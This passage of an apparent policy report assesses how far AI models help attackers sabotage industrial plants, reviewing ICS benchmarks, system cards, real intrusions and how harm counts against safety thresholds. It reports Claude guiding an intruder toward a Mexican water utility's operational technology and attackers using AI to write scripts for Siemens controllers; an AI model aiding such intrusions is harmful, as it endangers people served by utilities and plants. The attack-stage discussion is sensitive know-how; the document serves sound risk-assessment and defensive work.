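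The models in the Frenos study also didn't have to carry out their plans, and a plan that looks complete on paper can still fail at the first controller that behaves unexpectedly. The study is evidence that some models can put the stages of an attack in a sensible order for a given target, but not that they can complete any of them.

### What recent system cards report

Developers' own reports contain much less about industrial systems than about ordinary software. The system card for Mythos 5 includes AISI's result on Cooling Tower. Anthropic's system card for its successor, Mythos 5.1, reports no industrial test in its cyber section. That section covers four tests of finding and exploiting flaws in software such as browsers and operating systems. In one, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, up from 221 for Mythos 5.

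Those results are relevant to entry and perhaps to movement. They don't show whether Mythos 5.1 would get further than its predecessor on Cooling Tower, which a reviewer interested in power stations would want to know. This is a testing gap, in the sense used earlier, in the published evidence.

Anthropic nonetheless had to place the model in one of the two cyber tiers of its *Frontier Compliance Framework*. The lower tier is for models that give meaningful help with known techniques but still need people for large operations. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations autonomously and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier and wrote that it was getting closer to the upper one. As the system card describes them, the tiers depend on how much a model can do by itself, regardless of whether the target is a database or a chlorine tank.

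OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the higher of its two cyber levels. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a model already at the top level, an industrial test would no longer affect whether strict safeguards apply, but it would still help show how much harm someone could do by getting round them.

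The capabilities of freely available models also matter, because some developers measure uplift against them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. But AISI based this on general hacking tests and did not know whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. In *PLCBench*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 5 runs, compared with 38 for the closed GPT-5.5. This suggests that in the summer of 2026 a strong closed model still gave attackers a real advantage over open-weight models in attacking industrial controllers, though that advantage may last only months.

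The table sets the tests side by side.

| Test | Stages tested | Best result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, AISI | Movement; altering control | 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview | Entry; defenders who respond |
| *PLCBench*, Zhou and colleagues | Learning the process, in part; altering control | 38 of 48 runs, GPT-5.5 | Entry; movement; separate safety systems; operators |
| *CritBench*, Keppler and colleagues | Altering control; changing some protection settings | 98 percent of live tasks, GPT-5.1 with special tools | Entry; a running process |
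| Controller test, Forescout | Altering control, in part | One success with expert help | Entry; movement; a process |
| Planning study, Frenos | None carried out, only planned | About 90 percent, three unnamed models | Carrying out the plan |
| Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic | Skills useful for entry and movement | 245 of 250 trials on Firefox flaws | All the industrial stages |

Multiplying the two rows (3 in 10 times 38 in 48, or about 24 percent) does not give the chance that AI can attack a plant. The results come from different models, Cooling Tower already includes an industrial part, and neither test had a separate safety system of the kind that stopped the attack at Petro Rabigh.

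### AI in real intrusions

Unlike laboratory tests, field evidence involves real targets and defenders, but outsiders seldom know exactly what the AI contributed.

The clearest documented case at a utility is from Mexico, where an unidentified attacker broke into Monterrey's municipal water and drainage utility in January 2026 as part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* summarises an investigation by Dragos, which found that the attacker used AI tools extensively and that Claude guided the attacker from the utility's computers toward its operational technology. This isn't evidence that Claude helped anyone alter the water supply.

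A later wave of disruption at water systems is easy to confuse with an official warning about AI-generated scripts, because both became public in the same few weeks and both involve controllers at American utilities.

Cyware's *Coordinated Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), a briefing by a security company, reports attacks on water utilities in at least 12 states between 26 July and 10 August. The attackers changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their equipment, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some utilities had to suspend water service briefly, and others had sewage floods. In some towns the attackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution because low pressure can let contamination into the pipes.

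The attackers skipped most of the six stages. Cyware says they needed no software exploit, because the controllers were reachable from the public internet and accepted commands without checking who sent them. LevelBlue (2026), another security company, likewise concluded that ordinary engineering software, public technical knowledge and poor configuration can be enough to disrupt a utility.

*What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported on 20 August that investigators suspect groups linked to Iran. The evidence the security companies describe is indirect. LevelBlue found technical similarities with an earlier campaign by attackers affiliated with Iran, but noted in early August that the authorities had not publicly confirmed who was responsible for the incidents in Minnesota, one of the affected states. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*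 also described attribution as pending a federal investigation. These accounts explain the disruption without AI. The attackers may have used a model to find exposed devices or learn how the devices worked, but the attack as Cyware describes it didn't require one.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA (AA26-231A), warns of attackers who look for exposed or badly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers use AI and publicly available information to write scripts that can read and change what is stored in a controller, and they disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring software. The most heavily targeted sectors include water, energy and chemicals, and the targeted products include versions made for safety functions.

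The agencies explicitly report that attackers used AI, but they report no physical effects or damage. They describe attackers doing reconnaissance and developing capabilities, and judge that the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. They don't name a group or country. They say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working scripts, but don't explain how they identified the scripts as AI-generated or measured the reduction. The statement is credible because the agencies have access to secret intelligence, but a safety case can't treat it as a measurement of uplift.

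Press coverage has partly merged the two events. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) mentions the AI-generated scripts in its account of the recent attacks because the scripts target a type of device that played a key role at the water systems. The advisory doesn't say that the scripts caused the disruption there. Combining the two events suggests an AI-enabled attack on water supplies in 12 states, which neither source establishes.

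Sabin also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant around the same time and caused a four-day shutdown. The wider power supply wasn't affected. Markus Mueller, of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told her he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents. The type of plant and the devices the attackers reached aren't publicly known, so the case can't yet be used as evidence about AI.

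### Does AI supply the missing process knowledge?

The main disagreement is over whether AI gives unscrupulous groups the process knowledge they have mostly lacked. If AI only speeds up attacks on exposed devices, the likely result is more incidents like those at the water utilities. If it also provides that knowledge, a group that could previously cause only a nuisance might be able to cause a toxic release.

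Most of the security specialists Sabin interviewed in August lean toward the first view. They told her that AI reduces the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses but isn't fundamentally changing how attackers get into these systems. The Siemens advisory fits this view, since the attackers it describes rely on known flaws and weak passwords. So does Forescout's test, in which the model struggled even with an expert's help.

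The limited damage at the water utilities is weaker support than it looks, because it doesn't show that the attackers were incapable of severe harm. They may have lacked process knowledge, from AI or anywhere else, but they may also have wanted only to cause alarm or had no access to a strong model.

Zhou and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that attackers used to need knowledge of a particular target in advance, but capable agents can now gain it by interacting with the equipment. Their results partly support this. The models received no map of the controller and no instructions for the attack, yet GPT-5.5 succeeded with every combination of controller and process. Mueller similarly told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it.

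Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "process knowledge", which covers several kinds of knowledge:

- Knowledge of the equipment, such as how to communicate with a controller and which stored value runs which pump. *PLCBench* and *CritBench* both show that models can find much of this out.
- Knowledge of how the process responds to a change. *PLCBench* shows that the best model can learn this for simple processes, by trying things and watching the readings.
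- Knowledge of what would hurt people, meaning which condition leads to a release and whether the plant's protection would prevent it. No test described here required a model to work this out.

Dragos thought the last kind was decisive in the Triton attack. *PLCBench* supplied the equivalent information by naming the dangerous condition at the start.

The models also learned by experimenting on a running process with no one watching, where a mistake only used up one of their 100 actions. But at a real plant, clumsy experiments can trip the safety system or alert an operator. Stuxnet's makers avoided this by practising on real centrifuges. A model might let a poorer attacker practise on a simulation instead, but none of these tests covered that.

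But an intruder would often have more to work with than the models in *PLCBench* did. Engineering files are frequently stored on office computers, and in *CritBench* GPT-5.1 answered about 95 percent of questions about such files correctly. The general hazards of chlorine and ammonia are public knowledge, because plant engineers and firefighters need to know them. A model that can read a plant's files and can already answer questions about the chemistry may be close to identifying the dangerous condition. It would still have to work out details such as whether a relief valve is large enough, and a mistake would probably end in a shutdown.

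The evidence so far indicates that AI does more than speed up old attacks. Current models can supply knowledge of equipment and simple processes that attackers previously needed to have themselves. The evidence does not yet show that an attacker could learn from a model how to cause a disaster at a plant with its own safety system.

One kind of experiment could largely settle the question. Testers would recruit skilled hackers who know nothing about process engineering and divide them into three groups. One group would have ordinary software and the internet, another would also have the AI model, and the third would have an experienced process engineer in place of the model. All three would start inside the control network of a realistic simulated chemical plant, with copies of its engineering files. The plant would have a separate safety system, mechanical protection and people in the control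 room. The testers would ask each group to cause the most harmful release it could, without saying how.

The groups should be compared on how often they find a way to cause a real release and achieve it before the plant shuts down or the staff notice. If the hackers with the model did about as well as those with the engineer, and those with neither failed, the model would be supplying the scarce knowledge. If the model's group reached the controllers sooner but was no better at causing a release, Sabin's interviewees would be right, at least for that model and type of plant.

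Such a test would be expensive, and its detailed results would be dangerous to publish, so a government institute would be better placed to run it than a university. It would also need repeating, because a reassuring result would apply only to models about as capable as the one tested. For example, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in one version and completed it in the next.

An investigation of a real attack could provide similar evidence. In the Monterrey case, investigators were able to establish that the attacker had used Claude and what Claude had pointed out. If investigators found comparable records after a damaging attack by a group with no engineers, they might be able to tell whether the group already knew which valve mattered or learned it from a model.

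## Counting physical harm against the thresholds

Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold expressed in deaths or dollars requires both evidence that it helps attackers and an estimate of how much harm their attacks would do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a risk threshold combines the likelihood of a harm with its size, measured for example in fatalities or economic damage. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have good data on how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable data, so most set thresholds for capabilities instead. They choose those capabilities with some harm in mind, so a harm that nobody counts is unlikely to influence the choice.

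### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | People killed | Survivors with lasting injuries; deaths that come years later or that nobody traces to the attack |
| Injuries | People hurt | How badly, unless the count sets a minimum |
| Property loss | Wrecked equipment and buildings | People; lost production |
| People without service | The reach of a power, water or heating failure | How long it lasted, the weather, and who depended on the service |
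| Recovery cost | The work of cleaning computers and restarting operations | Harm to anyone outside the organisation that pays |

Two American accidents in 2005 show that deaths and financial losses don't always rise in proportion. In January, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran onto a side track, hit a parked train and ruptured a tank car of chlorine. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192*, the gas killed nine people. About 554 went to hospital with breathing difficulties, and 75 were admitted. Total damages were just over $6.9 million. In March, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The losses at Texas City were more than 200 times those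 at Graniteville, but the number of deaths was less than twice as high.

Neither accident killed enough people to meet the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Graniteville would meet it if at least 42 of the people admitted to hospital survived with serious injuries, but its property damage was about 145 times too small to meet the $1 billion threshold, so how severe the release looks depends on which measure an assessor uses.

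If a count of people without service ignores duration and temperature, it could easily rank Ukraine's 2015 power cut, which lasted only hours, above the more dangerous loss of heating in Lviv. A "customer" is also just an account, which may belong to one flat or to a hospital.

Some analysts convert all harm into dollars using the value of a statistical life, the amount a government considers worth spending to prevent one death. At an illustrative $10 million per death, 60 deaths come to $600 million. An assessor who compared that sum with SB 53's $1 billion threshold would conclude that the harm was too small, although 60 deaths exceed the law's casualty threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion for biological attacks and compares casualties directly with the law's casualty threshold, because a dollar value per life would add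 another number for people to dispute.

### How published risk models count harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success causes. The result is in US dollars a year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure may kill people, but they count only economic harm "for simplicity".

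The omission matters most in two of the nine models, which describe well-resourced groups sabotaging electricity companies. In the smaller attack, tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days, which also disrupts hospitals. In the larger one, about a million customers lose power. Deaths are plausible in both, but they enter the total only if they are reflected in someone's financial losses.

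None of the nine models covers a toxic release or an attack on a waterworks, although Murray and colleagues list chemicals and water among the sectors they considered. They favoured types of attack that have happened often, which is reasonable for choosing among kinds of ransomware but tends to exclude rare attacks with severe consequences.

The results for electricity companies are also less certain than those for ransomware. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine risk models, the one on ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, language models made the estimates in place of experts. All the estimates depended on scores in two tests of general hacking skill. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

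Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure covers direct losses, response costs and security spending. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year, and attribute about 73 percent of the increase to phishing, common malware and similar low-skill crime. The Graniteville release caused $6.9 million in damages, about one part in 72,000 of the starting figure, so a similar release would barely change the total.

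The paper assumes that the harm from each successful attack stays constant, so AI can make attacks more frequent or more likely to work, but never worse. For industrial attacks, this is a bigger problem than the choice of unit, because it excludes the possibility that a group that used to shut plants down might learn from a model how to cause a release. The paper's equations allow harm per attack to rise, so someone could add this possibility. The biological half of the paper uses casualties as its unit, but it assigns no numbers to them and covers only biological agents, so neither half covers a chemical release.

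### How large physical harm can be

The deadliest case here is the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when a pesticide plant in the Indian city leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, over the surrounding settlements. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* puts the number killed at more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Even the lowest figure would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, while Graniteville and Texas City would fall far short of it.

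The amount of gas doesn't explain the difference between Bhopal and Graniteville. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, a paper on how such gases affect the body, gives an estimate of about 40 tons released at Bhopal over 90 minutes. The ruptured car at Graniteville was carrying 90 tons of chlorine. The gases differ in toxicity, and the neighbourhoods were also different. At Bhopal the vapour stayed close to the ground and spread through areas where many people lived in poor housing.

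*Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* reports that even after the Bhopal disaster, computer models of the plume were very imprecise because there was too little local weather data. Researchers instead estimated exposure from how far people lived from the plant, how long the exposure lasted, and whether they fled or sheltered. Anyone forecasting the toll of a future attack also has to guess the weather.

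Texas City is a closer match for what an intruder could cause, because the disaster began inside the process. Operators overfilled a tower while an instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The pressure relief valves opened as designed but discharged into an outdated drum and stack that could not hold the liquid. The liquid spilled out, evaporated and ignited. A reviewer should therefore check both whether a plant has relief valves and where they discharge.

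All 15 people who died at Texas City were in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. The same explosion might have killed few people or none if BP had put the trailers elsewhere, a difference that no test of an AI model could reveal.

The best-known estimate of the cost of a long power failure comes from *Business blackout* (2015), a report by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, attackers damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators that supply the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. The cost to the American economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insured losses are $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion, less than a tenth of the total, so insurance claims would greatly understate the cost of such an attack.

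When it announced the study, Lloyd's also predicted more deaths as health and safety systems failed, and disruption to water supplies as electric pumps stopped. The headline results don't include an estimate of the deaths. This blackout would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm on cost alone. Damage to the generators and other property would count toward the property figure in SB 53, but the lost trade that makes a long blackout so expensive would not.

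The cost estimates vary because each version of the scenario assumes a different loss of electricity. In Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), the three losses are 13.5, 28.9 and 49.4 percent of what the region could generate in 30 days. The Cambridge researchers call the scenario a stress test, not a prediction, and note that few studies have estimated the cost of very large outages.

One entry in their data on past outages is also obviously wrong. It lists thunderstorms in July 2012 as cutting off more than 153 million customers in a single grid region, but the same document puts the combined population of that region and a neighbouring one at about 93 million. The error doesn't directly change the scenario's losses, which rest on an assumed timetable for restoring power, but the historical data can't show how likely such a blackout is.

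### Why an attack could differ from an accident

Accidents happen at more or less random times and places, but an attacker chooses the target and might also interfere with the warning. The crash at Graniteville woke people nearby, and the first emergency call came within a minute. In *Train Wreck and Chlorine Spill in Graniteville, South Carolina*, Dunning and Oswalt write that callers described a smell of bleach, that at least one identified chlorine, and that the spill killed "only" nine people. If intruders falsified what operators saw, a plant might take much longer to raise the alarm.

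In other respects an attack could do less harm. A command to a controller can't tear open a tank as a derailed train can. Gas that escapes through a valve has to pass through the plant's pipes, and staff may be able to shut it off by hand. Well-known accidents are also unrepresentative, because researchers rarely study leaks that hurt nobody. An assessor who treated Bhopal as a typical release would greatly exaggerate the danger.

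Past tolls are therefore most useful for setting a range. For a particular site, an assessor would learn more from how much of the chemical it holds, how quickly the chemical could escape, and how many people live or work nearby.

### A worked estimate

The following invented numbers describe attacks on a group of chemical sites over one year, first without AI and then with a model that helps attackers at two stages. Each probability applies only to attempts that passed the previous stage.

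| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of reaching the controls | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of defeating protection | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a release follows | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per release | 60 | 60 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1.2 | 7.2 |

Without AI, 20 attempts a year lead to four intrusions that reach the controls, 0.2 that also defeat protection, and 0.02 releases, or one every 50 years. At 60 deaths per release, that is 1.2 expected deaths a year. With AI, eight intrusions reach the controls, 1.2 also defeat protection, and there are 0.12 releases, or roughly one every eight years. Expected deaths rise to 7.2 a year.

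Suppose the cyber team counts only IT recovery costs, at an invented $2 million for each intrusion that reaches the controls. Its total doubles from $8 million to $16 million, while expected deaths rise sixfold. The total misses most of the increase in danger because getting past a safety system doesn't add to the cost of cleaning the computers. The chemical team counts weapons made, so it records zero in both cases. Management would see a modest rise in costs and no change in chemical risk, and neither team's figures would include the six additional expected deaths a year.

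The calculation multiplies its factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But some factors are much harder to estimate than others. The next table starts from the estimate with AI and changes one factor at a time. The ranges are also invented, except for deaths per release, which runs from Graniteville's toll to the lowest Bhopal estimate.

| Factor | Value used | Range tried | Expected deaths a year |
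|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 5 to 100 | 1.8 to 36 |
| Chance of reaching the controls | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 3.6 to 14.4 |
| Chance of defeating protection | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 24 |
| Chance that a release follows | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 36 |
| Deaths per release | 60 | 9 to 3,800 | 1.1 to 456 |

The number of deaths per release matters most for the total, but it doesn't affect the sixfold increase, which comes entirely from AI doubling one chance and tripling another. A developer could therefore be very unsure how many people a release would kill and still have a useful estimate of how much its model multiplies the risk, provided it had good evidence on both chances. Published tests provide some evidence on reaching the controls and almost none on defeating a plant's protection. The chance of defeating the protection could also rise twentyfold from 0.05 before reaching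 certainty, compared with fivefold for the chance of reaching the controls.

A ratio doesn't help if nobody attempts such an attack today. Murray and colleagues point out that the starting figure is then zero, and that choosing a realistic number of future attempts is a different problem from estimating a change. An absence of disasters is weak evidence either way, because even at the higher rate in this example, a decade would pass without any release about 30 percent of the time.

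An assessor also can't compare 7.2 deaths a year with SB 53's figure of more than 50, because the law's figure applies to people hurt in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues give the same warning about their own annual totals. If every release killed exactly 60 people, every release would exceed the legal figure. The average would also be 60 if nine releases in ten killed 10 people and the tenth killed 510, but an incident above the figure would then occur about once in 80 years instead of once in eight, with the same expected deaths a year. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of exceeding a given amount of harm, which they need to know for a threshold like SB 53's.

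### Four cases against the thresholds

The last table applies the thresholds to two real attacks and two hypothetical outcomes. In the third case, Triton causes a gas release that kills 60 people. In the fourth, intruders leave 500,000 people without safe tap water for two weeks, at a cost of $300 million and with no deaths traceable to the attack. Each case assumes a person directs the attack with a model's help. "Too small" means the threshold covers this kind of harm but requires more of it, so the label doesn't indicate a gap in coverage.

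| Threshold | Stuxnet as it happened | Triton as it happened | Triton with a release | Water-treatment attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber | Covered, probably too small: broken machines, no reported deaths | Covered, too small: a shutdown without damage | Testing gap: no published test includes a plant's separate safety system | Measurement gap: no stated way to count lost service |
| OpenAI, cyber | Covered, too small: no reported deaths, limited damage | Covered, too small: a shutdown without damage | Covered, too small: 60 deaths, not thousands | Measurement gap: counts casualties and economic damage, not lost service |
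| Meta, cyber | Covered, probably too small: limited damage | Covered, too small: a shutdown without damage | Testing gap: casualties count, but published tests include no industrial process | Measurement gap: counts casualties and money, not lost service |
| Anthropic, cyber tiers | Measurement gap: the published descriptions rank a model's abilities, not physical harm | Same | Same | Same |
| Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, chemical | Scope gap: no chemical weapon | Scope gap: no chemical weapon | Scope gap: the refinery already held the gas | Scope gap: no chemical weapon |
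| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Scope gap: a person directed the attack and no weapon was involved | Same | Scope gap, unless the gas counts as a weapon | Scope gap: a person directed the attack and no weapon was involved |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered as cyber if large-scale as well as sophisticated | Same | Testing gap: covered as CBRN, but no specific rule requires an industrial test | Covered as cyber if large-scale and sophisticated; developers choose how to count |

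The two Triton columns describe much the same intrusion, except that the safety controllers stopped the plant in only one of them. An assessor who entered only the real outcome would record some lost revenue. Thresholds are about what a model could help someone do, so the assessor should count the release and multiply its toll by the chance that the intruders would have caused it. That chance may be small, since it is unclear whether they knew how to cause a release.

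OpenAI's threshold is so high that repeated attacks would hardly change the result. At 7.2 expected deaths a year, it would take almost 280 years to reach 2,000 deaths.

The water-treatment attack needs another unit. A developer could multiply the number of people affected by the days they go without service, which gives seven million person-days without safe water. It would have to decide separately how many person-days count as severe, and probably set a lower threshold for losing heating in winter than for losing electricity in mild weather.

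## Choosing a responsible domain and writing the safety case

Before a developer can argue that its model is safe, someone must be responsible for the part of the argument that covers cyberattacks on industrial plants. The developer could assign this to its cyber team, because the attacker breaks in through computers, or to its CBRN team when the result is a toxic or radioactive release. It could also create a separate domain for critical infrastructure, or have several teams assess one shared scenario under a named lead. The choice affects which tests the developer runs on the model, which safeguards apply and who estimates the harm.

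### Giving the path to the cyber team

Microsoft takes this course. In the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 comparison of its members' cyber thresholds, Microsoft's High level covered a model that gives low- to medium-skill attackers meaningful help with "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure".

A developer can intervene most easily while the attacker is still working on computers. A filter that detects requests to break into a network can block them without determining whether the network belongs to a chemical plant or a bank. The cyber team would also be responsible for every physical result, including power cuts and loss of heating, which a chemical weapons specialist has no reason to study.

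However, cyber teams mostly test hacking. The Frontier Model Forum lists six skills that evaluators commonly test: reconnaissance, social engineering, writing malicious code, finding and exploiting flaws, using hacking tools, and operating inside networks. A model could excel at all six without knowing what happens in a chlorine tank. The Forum also observes that most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled groups. A capable hacking group that lacks only a process engineer therefore gets little attention, although it may have the most to gain from a model that can do the engineer's job.

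Under this option, a cyber team can hire process engineers and build industrial tests. But a team with a release date to meet will probably run the tests it already has unless the framework requires others.

### Giving toxic and radioactive releases to the CBRN team

Google's wording and the EU's Code of Practice both allow developers to treat a cyberattack that releases chemicals from a plant as a CBRN risk, since their CBRN definitions can include such a release. Chlorine causes the same injuries regardless of who released it. CBRN specialists are used to counting casualties, and they are more likely than hackers to know how a gas spreads and what dose is dangerous.

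The case is strongest for nuclear sites, because some of the expertise is secret and a cyber team couldn't easily hire people who have it. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, whose staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.

But this rule makes responsibility depend on the kind of harm an attack causes, which nobody testing the model beforehand could know. Intruders could ask a model the same questions about a waterworks before either stopping the pumps or releasing the chlorine. The cyber team would be responsible for the stopped pumps and the CBRN team for the chlorine release. No team would be responsible for a power cut unless the cyber team took it on.

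A developer could answer this by having the cyber team assess the intrusion and the CBRN team assess any toxic or radioactive result. That is a sensible division of work, but the teams would be sharing one scenario, and someone would still have to combine their assessments.

### Creating an infrastructure domain

A separate domain would give process engineers a permanent place in the assessment. It could also have its own unit of harm, such as days without safe water, which neither existing team has much reason to count.

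Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have no such domain in their frameworks. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is in its rules for customers, the *Usage Policy*, which has a separate section forbidding the compromise of critical infrastructure such as power grids, water treatment facilities, medical devices and telecommunication networks. The EU AI Act's Recital 110 also lists interference with critical infrastructure separately from cyber and CBRN capabilities.

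The new team would have to repeat much of the cyber team's work on breaking into networks and moving through them. There would also be disputes over which sites count as critical infrastructure. A developer could avoid both problems by reusing the cyber team's results for the early stages and defining the domain by physical harm instead of by industry. But there are currently so few industrial tests that the domain would have little evidence of its own. A separate domain will make more sense once developers run such tests routinely.

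### Sharing the scenario under one lead

When teams share a scenario, each assesses the stages it understands, and a named lead is responsible for the whole. Each team may assume that another has done the difficult part, so the lead needs the authority to refuse to sign the safety case until every stage has an assessment.

Google recognises that assessing risk involves abilities that cut across domains, such as using tools and understanding science, and it writes that it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing risks. But it develops its scenarios domain by domain, and it doesn't name a lead in its framework for a path to harm that crosses domains.

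This is the best of the four options, and someone from the cyber team should normally lead. Cyber thresholds already include most of these attacks, and cyber filters are the safeguards most likely to stop them. A process engineer should decide how bad the physical consequence could be, and the CBRN team should review any toxic or radioactive release. For an attack on a high-risk nuclear facility, where the attacker would probably have to enter the site, a nuclear security specialist should lead instead.

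### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, a method for plant owners that relies on this kind of mixed team. The laboratory's researchers had spent years finding and closing vulnerabilities in energy systems and had concluded that nobody could fix them all. Their method therefore starts with the physical events that an organisation could least tolerate and works back to the computers that could cause them. The work began in 2016 with $300,000 of seed money, according to Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, and the laboratory has since completed more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence sites.

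The method has four phases, which Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, describe as follows:

1. The team lists events that would stop the organisation from providing its essential services, drawing on past accidents and natural disasters as well as attacks. It removes any event that nobody could cause through computers and ranks the rest by severity.
2. It maps the systems that each of the worst events depends on.
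3. It works out what an attacker would need to know and reach in order to cause the event.
4. Engineers change the equipment or the process so that a digital attack can't have the physical effect. Where they can't, defenders use the list from the third phase to detect an attacker who is gathering that information.

The team ranks events by scoring each one 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria. Example criteria for electricity companies are the area affected, the length of the outage, how widely the affected equipment is used, safety, confidence in the restored system, and cost. Freeman and colleagues write that the ranking works best with both cybersecurity and engineering expertise, because recognising the worst events takes deep engineering knowledge.

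The method can narrow a problem considerably. Oberhaus describes a project with a large natural gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. The team narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection.

An AI developer would have to adapt the method, because Idaho's teams assume that the attacker already has every password, understands the process and owns the necessary equipment. That assumption is prudent for a plant owner, but a developer needs to know whether its model would supply those things. It should therefore test whether the model would supply each attacker requirement listed in the third phase.

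The other change is to the severity scores, which measure what the organisation can withstand, whereas a developer has to consider the public. The example safety criterion counts only direct harm, not safety problems that arise from a long outage, so it would miss most of the danger in a case like Lviv's.

### One regulator for chemicals and computers

The United States once had a single regulator for both the physical and computer security of high-risk chemical plants. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007, and the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, later ran the programme. Plants had to report the dangerous chemicals they held and follow a site security plan. According to the Congressional Record (2023), Laurel Lee, who led a bill to extend the programme, told the House that its standards included protection against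 cyber threats.

Because these duties applied to a site and its chemicals, nobody had to decide whether an attack through the controllers was a cyber or a chemical matter. That is a good argument for giving one owner the whole attack path. But the law exempted public water systems, so CFATS never covered the chlorine at a waterworks.

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Without that authority, CISA can't inspect plants under the programme or make them follow their security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. CISA still offers voluntary help through its ChemLock service.

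CFATS had not returned by September 2026. According to *Chemical Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), plants are now responsible for finding and reducing their own security risks. About 89 million people lived or worked near a facility with high-risk chemicals in 2025. The number of CISA staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

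A safety case therefore can't cite CFATS as a barrier to an attack. The lapse also shows the risk of relying on a single owner, since the federal requirements for both kinds of security ended on the same day. A developer that gives the whole path to one team should decide in advance who takes over if it disbands that team.

The officials and industry representatives GAO interviewed considered the loss of staff vetting the most serious consequence. Plants can no longer have the government check their workers against its terrorist watchlist. This matters for AI because a plant worker may already understand the process and have access to the site, and lack only the ability to alter the controllers. A model that was good at hacking could supply that ability even if it knew little about chemistry.

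### Building the argument

The template by Goemans and colleagues is a useful starting point for the safety case. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The top claim is too broad to prove directly, so the developer breaks it down into narrower claims that are specific enough to test.

The argument relies mainly on two kinds of step. In decomposition, the developer divides a claim into parts, for example by dividing cyber risk into particular kinds of attack. In substitution, the developer replaces a claim about the real world with one about a test, such as "the model fails these exercises". Each step needs its own supporting claim, either that the parts are complete or that the test resembles reality. The developer should also state the known reasons why a claim might fail ("defeaters" in the template).

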